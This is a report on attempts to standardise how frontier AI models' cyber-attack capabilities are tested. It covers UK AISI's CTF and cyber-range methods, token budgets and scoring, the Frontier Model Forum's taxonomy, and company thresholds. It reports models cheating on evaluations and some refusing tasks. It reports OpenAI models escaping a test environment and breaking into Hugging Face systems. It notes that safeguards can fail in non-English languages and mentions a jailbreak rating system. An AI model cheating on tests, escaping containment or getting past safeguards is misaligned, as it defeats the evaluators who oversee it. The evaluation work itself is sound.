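# Attempts to agree on standards for evaluating the cyber capabilities of frontier AI

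## What a cyber evaluation is and what there is to agree on

A cyber evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model can attack or defend computer systems. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, test their own models, and governments and outside firms test them too. Each tester chooses its own tasks, equipment and scoring method, so two testers can report very different percentages for the same model without either having made a mistake. Since late 2024, companies, researchers and governments have made several attempts to agree on standards, including an industry list of test categories and a classified benchmark in the United States.

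A few organisations are involved in most of these attempts. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where it leads unclassified evaluations and helps industry with voluntary standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 by re-establishing the US AI Safety Institute under that name, and NIST's official page now gives its name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which ten government members work on common ways of measuring AI. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft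 and OpenAI, publishes shared safety practices. There are also specialist testing firms such as Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

### One test from start to finish

In July 2026 UK AISI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with the best closed ones. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the comparison in enough detail to follow step by step.

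The test starts with a set of tasks, which for UK AISI were 70 capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs). These are contained hacking puzzles that a model solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. They require skills such as cryptography, breaking into web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). UK AISI sorts them by how much experience a person would need: 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten.

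Another evaluator could mix the levels differently, which would change the average. UK AISI has 96 tasks but left 26 out to compare new models with old ones. Results also depend on what an evaluator means by "hard". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the same model solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, where each task would take an expert eight hours or more.

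Tasks can also become less informative over time. If a model saw the tasks or their answers in training, its score partly reflects memory. This is called contamination, and it is a concern with CTFs because people post solutions online. Keeping tasks private lowers the risk but prevents outsiders from inspecting them. A test can also become saturated, when models score so high that it no longer separates them. UK AISI's longest tasks are nearly saturated.

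Next, the evaluator has to turn the model into something that can act, since a language model only puts out text. A scaffold is software that does this by repeatedly passing the model's commands to a computer, feeding back the results and keeping a memory of the work. The evaluator also picks the tools, such as a command line or a library for writing exploits, words the instructions, and may train the model further. Elicitation means all of this prompting, equipping and tuning, which lets a test show what the model can do. UK AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A developer who knows its own model well might get more out of it. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that it is difficult to compare results between developers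 without standard elicitation.

The evaluator then sets a limit on attempts and tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and they serve as a rough measure of computing effort. UK AISI allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The token limit can change the result a great deal. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could finish with 80% reliability tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, this rose to roughly 14 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first, and a failure may only mean that the run ended too early.

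UK AISI keeps the low token cap because, together with a simple scaffold, it makes results comparable over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI can no longer calculate a time horizon. The cap seems to have had little effect on the July comparison, since the open-weight models still matched the same closed models when UK AISI ran all 96 tasks at 50 million tokens.

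Each flag is either right or wrong, but evaluators still have to choose how to combine the results of five attempts at a task. UK AISI reported the average success rate. Other evaluators use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its average is 30%, while its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The gap is usually smaller in real suites, because they contain some tasks that a model always solves and others that it never does. Evaluators also need rules for refusals and cheating. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and UK AISI tried again, though a stricter tester could have marked a failure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators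 must decide, for example, whether a flag counts if the model took it from a solution file that someone forgot to delete.

Each model ends up with a percentage score. UK AISI matched open-weight models with closed models that had about the same score, compared their release dates, and put the open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. The larger figure comes from a separate test on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model can attempt an attack of many steps. UK AISI treats that comparison as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The number of runs is also small. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the whole attack on a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and UK AISI later reported 3 of 10, a difference that means almost nothing with only ten runs.

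All of this affects comparability, the property that a difference between two results reflects the models and not the way evaluators tested them. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network's members call for identical scoring in every case, but they let the purpose of the evaluation determine whether prompts and settings should also be identical, because a prompt that works badly with a model gives little evidence of what that model could do with a better one. Testing all models under the same conditions and testing each under its best conditions are both defensible ways to compare them fairly, but the two may rank the models differently.

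### Capability, safeguards and harm

Even if everyone tested the same way, people would still use one score to answer three different questions: what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how much real-world harm would follow.

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator tries to remove its protections. UK AISI tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). A safeguard evaluation leaves the protections on and checks whether they stop harmful use. Confusing the two is an easy and serious mistake. A very capable model that refuses every request to attack something scores zero, and a reader who doesn't know the filters were on will think the model is weak. The Frontier Model Forum has kept the two kinds of test separate since its first general taxonomy, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety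 Evaluations*.

Harm is the furthest removed from what a score measures. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker as a gate. Every attacker arrives with part of a ladder, made of skill, money and infrastructure, and AI may add rungs. On this view, a raw success rate matters less than uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model than with other available resources. Measuring uplift requires trials with human participants, and CAISI's guidance on how to run them is still a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

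Test networks are also easier to attack than real ones. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. David Slater, co-founder of the testing company Armadin, told Axios that current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His criticism of the scores is fair, but it doesn't show that the models are safe. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which no benchmark score measured.

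### Five levels of agreement

Parties who want common ground can look for it at five levels.

- Words. In this account a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an evaluation is the whole test, including how someone runs it. The International Network calls the set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole activity a "testing run", and remarks that others use the words differently. The work of getting the best out of a model is "elicitation" to the Network and "performance optimisation" to NIST.
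- Types of test. Parties can agree that a quiz about security, a CTF, a cyber range and a trial with human participants are different instruments, and on what each is good for.
- Procedure, meaning the tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring rule of the worked example.
- Thresholds for action. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will assess further or add safeguards. Several companies set theirs at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that such words leave each developer to use its own judgement.
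- Reporting. Some organisations publish the limits they put on a test, but the practice is not yet consistent, as UK AISI and Irregular found in UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends more: a curve of performance against computing budget in place of a single number, with the choices of procedure spelled out.

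Companies can agree at one level and still differ at the next. Two companies can use the same word for the same type of test but give their models budgets that differ twentyfold. They can also run an identical test and disagree about which score should worry them. Sharing a procedure matters most for comparability, but it is probably the hardest part, because each additional party that holds the tasks increases the risk that they leak into training data. Agreeing on what to report takes less effort and lets readers see when two results are not comparable, although it does not make them comparable.

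Agreements also differ in how much they bind those who adopt them. A taxonomy, an agreed set of named categories with definitions, lets its adopters understand each other's terms but doesn't commit them to running particular tests. A best-practice guide goes further and recommends how to do the work, but an evaluator can ignore it without penalty. CAISI's draft guide to automated benchmarks is voluntary in this way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* put it out for comment in January 2026.

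A formal technical standard is issued by a recognised standards body, whose members agree on the text by consensus. Its requirements must be precise enough to check whether a test meets them. In the United States, even a formal standard is normally voluntary and becomes binding only when a law, regulator or contract requires it. NIST lists both the vocabulary and the testing methods among the AI topics that urgently need standardisation.

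### What rests on the results

The scores have mattered outside the profession since 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including all six current members of the FMF. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, to assess whether its models had crossed those thresholds, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all.

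Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records, and the AI Seoul Summit made them the general expectation. But *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, prescribes no particular test or common threshold. Companies were asked to take account of "emerging best practice" and international standards, but little of either existed for cyber evaluations at the time, so each company wrote its own thresholds and chose its own evidence.

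A developer's decision to add safeguards can now depend on details of how an evaluation is run. UK AISI and Irregular give the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it over a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also observe, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that new legislation increasingly uses the company frameworks to hold developers to account.

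Governments have begun to act on the results of cyber evaluations. Under Executive Order 14409, the United States designates certain models as "covered frontier models" because of their advanced cyber capabilities, and the designation affects what access the government seeks to them. Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process, while leading developers were objecting to testing that was still largely ad hoc.

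Public claims about the speed of progress are based on the same numbers. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That estimate assumes 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens per task, UK AISI found a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year.

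## The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of cyber evaluations

Companies need common names for the tests they already run before they can share tasks or procedures. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum proposed such names on 13 February 2026, in the second section of *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. The Forum calls them an "initial taxonomy" and wants it to document how developers currently understand cyber evaluations and to build consensus around that understanding. The taxonomy sorts evaluations by method (how the tester designs the study, such as a multiple-choice quiz or a simulated break-in) and by domain (which skill the study tests, such as reconnaissance or malware writing).

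The taxonomy's definitions are clear and mostly uncontroversial, but problems appear as soon as the FMF uses them to classify real tests in its own tables. The tables also show that the member companies have few public benchmarks in common.

### Two taxonomies from December 2024

The FMF had published two earlier taxonomies, both on 20 December 2024. One covered all the safety evaluations that developers run before releasing a model, and it separated an evaluation's method from its objective. The methods were benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts, usually by experts, to bring out harmful behaviour) and controlled trials. The objectives were to find the upper limit of a dangerous capability without safeguards, to check what the model will still do with them, and to measure uplift. Developers could use any method for any objective, for instance by running the same benchmark before and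 after adding safeguards.

In its other taxonomy, which covered biological risks, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) kept the methods but replaced the objectives with domains, such as scientific reasoning and hazardous biological knowledge. Safeguard evaluations therefore had no category of their own. The FMF classed them as one of three kinds of benchmark, alongside tests of knowledge and tests of capability, and added that some evaluations within a domain could also count as safeguard evaluations.

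The FMF based the cyber taxonomy on the biological one, keeping the three kinds of benchmark and much of the wording. It added two methods from the security profession, CTFs and cyber ranges, both of which test AI agents. But the biological taxonomy already listed agent tests under capability benchmarks, and the FMF kept that listing. A test in which an agent attacks something can therefore be classed as a capability benchmark, a CTF or a cyber range.

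### Who wrote it and who checked it

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's *Publications* page. The FMF published its first guidance on testing, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, in July 2024. The guidance was based on interviews and workshops with members' safety experts, and warned that researchers had "little scientific consensus" to draw on.

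The Frontier Model Forum attributes the cyber report to "expert discussions among FMF member firms". For the biological taxonomy, it also credited a group of outside experts in AI and biology, but it mentions no such group for the cyber report. Outsiders may still have had some influence, since the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page describes regular contact with specialists in network security, cryptography and incident response, and with people in universities and government.

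According to the same page, experts review everything before publication, because writing about AI and cyberattacks can give attackers ideas. The members may therefore share more detail with each other than they publish. If they do, the taxonomy could help them compare results in ways that nobody outside the FMF can check.

It isn't always clear whether the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is describing what companies do or recommending it. In the PDF, the FMF writes that companies "should" set out kill chains, the sequences of steps that make up an attack, but in the web version it writes that they "often" do. The taxonomy is mostly descriptive. The FMF defines five methods and lists weaknesses for three of them, but doesn't tell developers which methods to use or how many.

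### The methods

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) style exercise, an agent works through structured challenges in an isolated environment. It might look for a vulnerability, solve a cryptographic puzzle or respond to a simulated attack, usually within a time limit. The Frontier Model Forum values these exercises because success is clearly defined and tasks can be made steadily harder. It gives the example of Hack The Box, where agents try to break into virtual machines and evaluators can see how well they do at different stages of an attack.

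The FMF lists more weaknesses for CTFs than for any other type of evaluation, starting with elicitation. Developers may fine-tune a model, rework its prompts or give it hacking tools such as pwntools, a library for writing exploits, and the FMF proposes no standard way of doing so. In a CTF, the model is also told what to look for, whereas a real intruder often has to work out which of many possible targets is worth attacking and may not know whether a way in exists. Finally, the model's training data may have included published solutions.

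On a cyber range, the agent has to plan over several stages and adjust as it learns more. Testers can also use ranges to examine defensive work, such as detecting threats or responding to incidents. The FMF considers ranges more realistic than CTFs but notes that they have the same elicitation problem and usually contain no defenders.

Benchmarks, in the FMF's sense, are sets of structured questions or tasks that testers can repeat easily and usually score automatically. They come in three kinds:

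- Knowledge benchmarks use multiple-choice or open questions about security.
- Capability benchmarks give an agent practical tasks.
- Safeguard evaluations send the model potentially harmful requests and check how it responds.

The FMF presents standardisation as the main strength of benchmarks, because every model gets the same questions. It names contamination and saturation as their weaknesses.

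In red-team exercises, security experts work directly with the model, asking it to help write exploits, find vulnerabilities or manipulate victims. They can follow up anything odd, so they may find behaviour that fixed tests would miss. The FMF adds that automated versions are being developed.

The last method is the controlled trial, or uplift study. Researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with the model or with only existing resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do on security tasks. It is the only method in the taxonomy that directly measures the model's effect on a person.

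The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) doesn't list specific weaknesses for red-teaming or controlled trials, though both have some. Two teams of experts won't try the same things, so a red-team exercise that finds little may show only that the team didn't think of the right approach. In April 2025, the FMF's *Frontier Capability Assessments* had noted that studies with human participants take longer than automated tests, but can examine complex scenarios in more depth and give better evidence about the real world.

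According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test at three stages: before adding any safety measures, after adding them, and as close as possible to release. These stages cover part of what the general taxonomy called the objective, but they are not one of the cyber taxonomy's two dimensions, and the FMF's tables don't label evaluations by stage.

### The domains

The FMF groups the skills that evaluators currently test under one heading, "Cyber Operation Assistance".

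- Reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a target, either from public sources or by probing its network.
- Social engineering is the manipulation of people. In a phishing simulation, the model might try to persuade someone to download a malicious attachment or give away sensitive information.
- Malicious code generation covers programs that encrypt a victim's files, steal data, record keystrokes or flood a service with traffic.
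- Vulnerability discovery and exploitation includes breaking encryption, extracting information from digital artefacts, finding memory errors in compiled programs and attacking web applications. The FMF notes that evaluators often use public CTFs here.
- Tool usage means running commands and scripts, or operating attack software such as Metasploit.
- Network operations range from scanning a network to moving through it, gaining higher privileges and staying hidden. CTFs can test the simpler parts, while ranges test whether an agent can put them together.

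These domains overlap heavily. An agent that breaks into a simulated company will probably use tools, scan the network and exploit a vulnerability, so one successful run belongs in at least three domains. Tool usage is more a means to the others than a separate goal. The Frontier Model Forum's earlier biological taxonomy divided hazardous knowledge into the steps of an attack, from first idea to release and amplification, and put a model's ability to carry out steps by itself in a separate domain. The cyber taxonomy does not separate knowledge from the ability to act on it.

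All six domains concern attack. None covers defensive skills such as detecting intrusions or repairing vulnerable code, even though the FMF mentions detection as a use of cyber ranges and wants companies to weigh the benefits to defenders.

### The FMF's labels on real tests

The report contains two lists of tests. The first has nine public benchmarks that member companies have cited in model cards and technical reports. The second, an appendix, gives method labels to published evaluations from companies, universities and governments. Comparing the lists shows how the labels work in practice.

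| Benchmark | Members that cite it | Method label in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta | CTF exercise, cyber range exercise |
| SWE-bench Verified | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Not in the appendix |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | Capability benchmark |
| CyberGym | Anthropic | Capability benchmark |
| CyberSecEval 4 | Meta | Not in the appendix |
| CTIBench | Amazon | Not in the appendix |
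| CyberMetric | Amazon | Knowledge benchmark |
| SecBench | Microsoft | Knowledge benchmark |
| SECURE | Amazon | Not in the appendix |

Cybench, a public collection of CTF challenges, is the clearest example of a test that the taxonomy classifies inconsistently. The Frontier Model Forum includes it among the benchmarks, but in the appendix labels it as a CTF exercise and a cyber range exercise, not as any kind of benchmark. The Forum likewise labels two other works with "benchmark" in their titles only as CTF exercises. One is a CTF dataset from a team led by Shao, and the other is a set of challenges from the security company XBOW.

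"CTF" describes what a task looks like, and "benchmark" describes how a tester packages and scores tasks, so both labels correctly describe a fixed collection of CTF tasks. Listing them as alternatives was a mistake, and it makes the labels harder to interpret. For example, the appendix lists a CTF exercise, a capability benchmark and a knowledge benchmark for Amazon's evaluation of its Nova 2.0 Lite model. Amazon cites Cybench, but a reader can't tell from the labels whether Cybench is the CTF exercise, the capability benchmark or both.

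Safeguard evaluations fit the FMF's definition of benchmarks even less well. Under that definition, benchmarks assess the "understanding and capabilities" of models, and a test of whether a model refuses to write ransomware assesses neither. A high score on a capability benchmark is also a reason for concern, while a high refusal rate is reassuring. If a company reported only that it had run "cyber benchmarks", readers could not tell whether it had tested capabilities or safeguards.

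The Frontier Model Forum's report describes safeguard evaluations again in a later section on whether safeguards work, this time as a way to test protections. They fit better there. Red-teaming also appears in both sections, first to probe offensive capabilities and then to attack the finished system with its protections on. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "red-teaming" alone whether the safeguards were active, although that can decide the result.

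SWE-bench Verified raises a different problem because it doesn't test hacking. Models have to fix real software faults that programmers have reported on GitHub. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* listed SWE-bench under autonomous capabilities, as a sign of how well a model might use tools and write code unaided. Ten months later, the Forum included SWE-bench Verified in a table it describes as a list of "offensive cyber benchmarks".

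There is a reasonable case for using a code-repair test such as SWE-bench Verified as an early signal of cyber capability. The FMF argued in the April 2025 report that general benchmarks correlate with performance in specialised areas. If a new model does no better on them than an older one that its developer considered safe, it probably needs less scrutiny. Repairing code also requires some of the same skills as attacking it, such as understanding a large unfamiliar program. But a model can learn to fix ordinary faults without learning to exploit them, and the score can't show whether it has. The table would be more useful if it marked SWE-bench Verified as a proxy for cyber capability. The appendix contains similar proxies, including DebugBench, which tests debugging, and OpsEval, which covers running IT systems.

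The appendix has 44 rows but only 43 separate works, because CyberGym appears twice, once under "Wang et al." and once under "Zhun et al." Going by the appendix's labels, 20 works include a CTF exercise, 15 a knowledge benchmark, 13 a capability benchmark, 8 a cyber range and 5 a safeguard evaluation. Only 2 include red-teaming and 2 a controlled trial, both of the latter from Meta. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the list is incomplete, so the exact proportions don't mean much. Still, controlled trials, which measure uplift directly, are among the rarest methods on the list, even though almost all of the companies' thresholds refer to uplift.

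The FMF labels every work in the appendix by method but not by domain. A reader who wants to find evaluations of social engineering, for example, has to open the papers one by one. The domains may be useful, but the FMF hasn't yet shown that it can use them to classify real tests.

### How many tests the companies share

Seven of the nine benchmarks are each cited by only one member company. The other two are Cybench, which Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite, and SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cite.

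The six companies form 15 pairs. Three pairs share Cybench, and another three share SWE-bench Verified. The remaining nine have no benchmark in common, and Microsoft shares none with any other member. Without SWE-bench Verified, only the three Cybench pairs would share a benchmark, and the table would have none for comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind.

These numbers probably understate how much the companies' testing overlaps, because the benchmark table covers only public benchmarks and the Frontier Model Forum describes it as non-comprehensive. For example, all four of Google's entries in the appendix are labeled CTF, but its only entry in the benchmark table is SWE-bench Verified. The table doesn't show which CTFs Google runs, so any overlap with other companies' CTFs is of little use to outsiders.

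The numbers could also overstate how comparable the evaluations are. A citation shows only that a company mentioned a benchmark, so even the three companies that cite Cybench could each have run it differently.

### What the categories make comparable

The taxonomy can prevent some crude mistakes in comparing scores. A reader who knows that one company's 80% comes from a knowledge quiz and another's 40% from a cyber range won't conclude that the first model is better at hacking. The categories also help readers find gaps in a company's testing. A company that has run only knowledge benchmarks, for example, has no evidence about what its model does as an agent.

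Results with the same label may still differ in everything else that affects a score. For example, the label "cyber range" doesn't indicate how hard the network was to break into. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) uses it for both a small, weakly defended company network and one with stronger controls and no planted way in.

The FMF could remove most of the confusion by recording the form of the tasks, the state of the safeguards and the domain separately, instead of treating them as competing labels. Cybench would then be classified as a fixed set of CTF tasks, and a company that ran it would also report whether the model's safeguards were on. The change would be small because the FMF already separated method from objective in this way in its general taxonomy of 2024.

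Even with a tidy classification, readers wouldn't know how much elicitation each developer did. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that standardised evaluation frameworks, shared red-teaming methods and common benchmarks remain future work. It doesn't explain why six companies that already meet regularly haven't agreed on them. Part of the reason may be that common tests require companies to reveal more to competitors and potential attackers than shared terminology does.

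The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has begun to address the second worry in biology. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* of March 2025 sets out three tiers of disclosure, which separate what a developer should publish from what it should share more narrowly. The FMF has covered evaluation types, thresholds and safeguards for both biology and cyber, but its list of publications includes no reporting tiers for cyber evaluations.

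### Six companies and the rest of the field

An obvious objection to the taxonomy is that the Frontier Model Forum's six members, all American companies, are only part of the field. Of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, ten are outside the Forum. In April 2025 the Forum counted 12 major developers with published safety frameworks. No Chinese developer is a member, although UK AISI found in its July comparison, which included DeepSeek V4-Pro, that the leading open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones.

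The absence of most open-weight developers affects the taxonomy's content. Safeguard evaluations are most informative when the developer controls access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that targeted fine-tuning can undo safety training, and anyone who downloads a model can try it, so an open-weight model's good results on a safeguard evaluation may hold only until someone retrains it. The taxonomy has no category that covers this problem. Developers who release their weights would have had good reason to ask for one, and Meta, which has released open-weight models, could have done so.

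The companies also have a conflict of interest, since they are naming the tests by which others will judge them. Signs of this are hard to find in the taxonomy. The weaknesses that the FMF lists make its members' own results look less reliable, and it attributes only 11 of the 43 works in the appendix to member companies, though employees of members wrote some of the others.

The reasons for starting with these companies are mainly practical. To find the upper limit of a model's capability, a tester needs a version without safeguards and preferably the ability to fine-tune it, ideally before release. For a closed model, outsiders need the developer's permission for this access. The members also make the decisions that depend on the results, so a vocabulary they rejected would have little effect. Six companies can also agree on a text sooner than a larger group could.

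This seems a sensible way to produce a first draft, and the FMF invites comments from anyone who wants to refine or harmonise the work. The method is a weaker basis for claiming consensus, because other evaluators may use the same terms without having adopted the taxonomy. The FMF's appendix records that UK AISI was already publishing CTF results in 2024, almost two years before the cyber report, and both organisations took the term "CTF" from the security profession.

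### Publications since February 2026

In September 2026, the FMF's list of publications included briefs on incident reporting (May) and security practices for AI agents (June), but no new version of the cyber taxonomy. In testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June, the FMF's executive director stressed the growing importance of understanding how frontier AI affects American cybersecurity and critical infrastructure (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

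Two later documents address evaluation more directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyber. It considers the language of the test, which is missing from the February taxonomy. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. A model that refuses a harmful request in English might therefore comply in another language, and testing its safeguards only in English would miss this.

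*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that in November the FMF had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get around a model's safeguards. The system is modelled on CVSS, the scale security professionals use to rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. The ratings would reflect how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. If companies adopt the system, they could compare failures of their safeguards in common terms, which the February taxonomy doesn't allow. It would not help them compare what their models can do in a CTF or on a cyber range.

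## How six companies word their cyber thresholds

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published frameworks that treat advanced cyberattacks as a key risk and set thresholds for when test results call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum's February 2026 report lists the companies' cyber thresholds side by side. The companies have similar concerns, but their wording differs enough that a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's.

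### Four kinds of threshold

The FMF distinguishes four ways of defining a threshold:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power that goes into training a model.
- A capability threshold is something the model is able to do, such as finding unknown flaws in software.
- An outcome threshold is a harmful event that the model would help to bring about, such as the takeover of a corporate network.
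- A risk threshold is a limit on how likely or how severe the harm may be.

Developers can easily measure compute, but a model that took more compute to train isn't always more dangerous. Risk thresholds deal with harm directly, but to apply one a developer has to estimate the probability of future attacks, and the methods researchers have proposed give very uncertain estimates. Capability thresholds are a compromise between compute and risk thresholds, which helps explain why they have become the most common kind. Outcome thresholds connect a model to real damage, but scenarios that are both realistic and complete are hard to write.

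The FMF suggests that developers could use a compute threshold to pick out the models worth examining, then compare each with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable.

The FMF's table classifies Meta's thresholds as outcome thresholds and the other companies' as capability thresholds. These labels don't separate the companies very well. One of Meta's outcomes is the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, which is also a capability. Google's "capability" threshold refers to additional expected harm, which sounds more like a risk threshold.

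### The wording in February 2026

Many of the thresholds mention zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched. The table below shortens the wording that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) recorded. The FMF left the company name out of one row, which must be Google's because every other member has its own row.

| Company | Threshold, shortened |
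|---|---|
| Amazon | Material uplift that lets a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days, developing complex malware or running large, stealthy intrusions |
| Google | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
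| Meta | Any of three outcomes: automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them; widespread economic damage from fraud at scale |
| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift for attackers of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Critical: meaningful uplift for low-skilled attackers in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or new strategies against hardened targets for experts |
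| OpenAI | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: creating zero-day exploits of all severities for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal |

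Microsoft also has two lower levels. A model at Low can help gather public information about cyber threats, and one at Medium can partly automate simple attacks such as phishing.

### What has changed since

Anthropic's entry was out of date within two weeks, because on 24 February 2026 the company completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest in METR's *Published company policies*, has a table of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one automated research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and it may think that cyberattacks alone would rarely be that bad.

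Anthropic still has cyber thresholds, but they are now in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it announced in December 2025 and which sets tiers for several risks, including cyber offence. It wrote the framework to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The move could make the commitment firmer, because Anthropic can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes but has to keep a compliance framework for as long as the law requires one.

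OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) repeated the company's earlier definition of Critical almost word for word. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model that has reached High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that has reached Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI has a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The top cyber tier in that document matches Critical. The tier below is close to High but requires the model to provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that helped only large criminal groups or states could therefore reach High without reaching that lower tier. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

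Google's and Meta's entries may also be out of date, because Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks. The comparisons below use the February wording unless they mention a later document.

### Where the companies agree

The Frontier Model Forum reports an emerging consensus around two abilities: significantly helping people with little security expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, known as non-expert uplift, and carrying out a whole attack without human help. It worries about autonomous attacks because they could run continuously against many targets at once, while the speed of a human attack depends on how many skilled people are available.

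The table partly supports this. In these extracts, only Amazon and Microsoft mention attackers of limited skill. Meta and OpenAI clearly describe attacks that are automated from start to finish, and Anthropic arguably does too. The full frameworks may cover both ideas in more detail than the extracts.

The companies agree more widely on the discovery of new vulnerabilities, which all except Google mention. The FMF calls this a critical escalation point. A model that can exploit only known flaws is of little use against an organisation that installs updates promptly, but a zero-day may still work.

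### Where the wording diverges

In the extracts, four companies do not define the word they use for the amount of help. Amazon uses "material", Anthropic "significantly", Google "sufficient" and Microsoft "meaningful". The FMF thinks that this subjectivity may make it harder to set comparable safety benchmarks across companies, and that agreeing on what counts as "significant" uplift may be useful.

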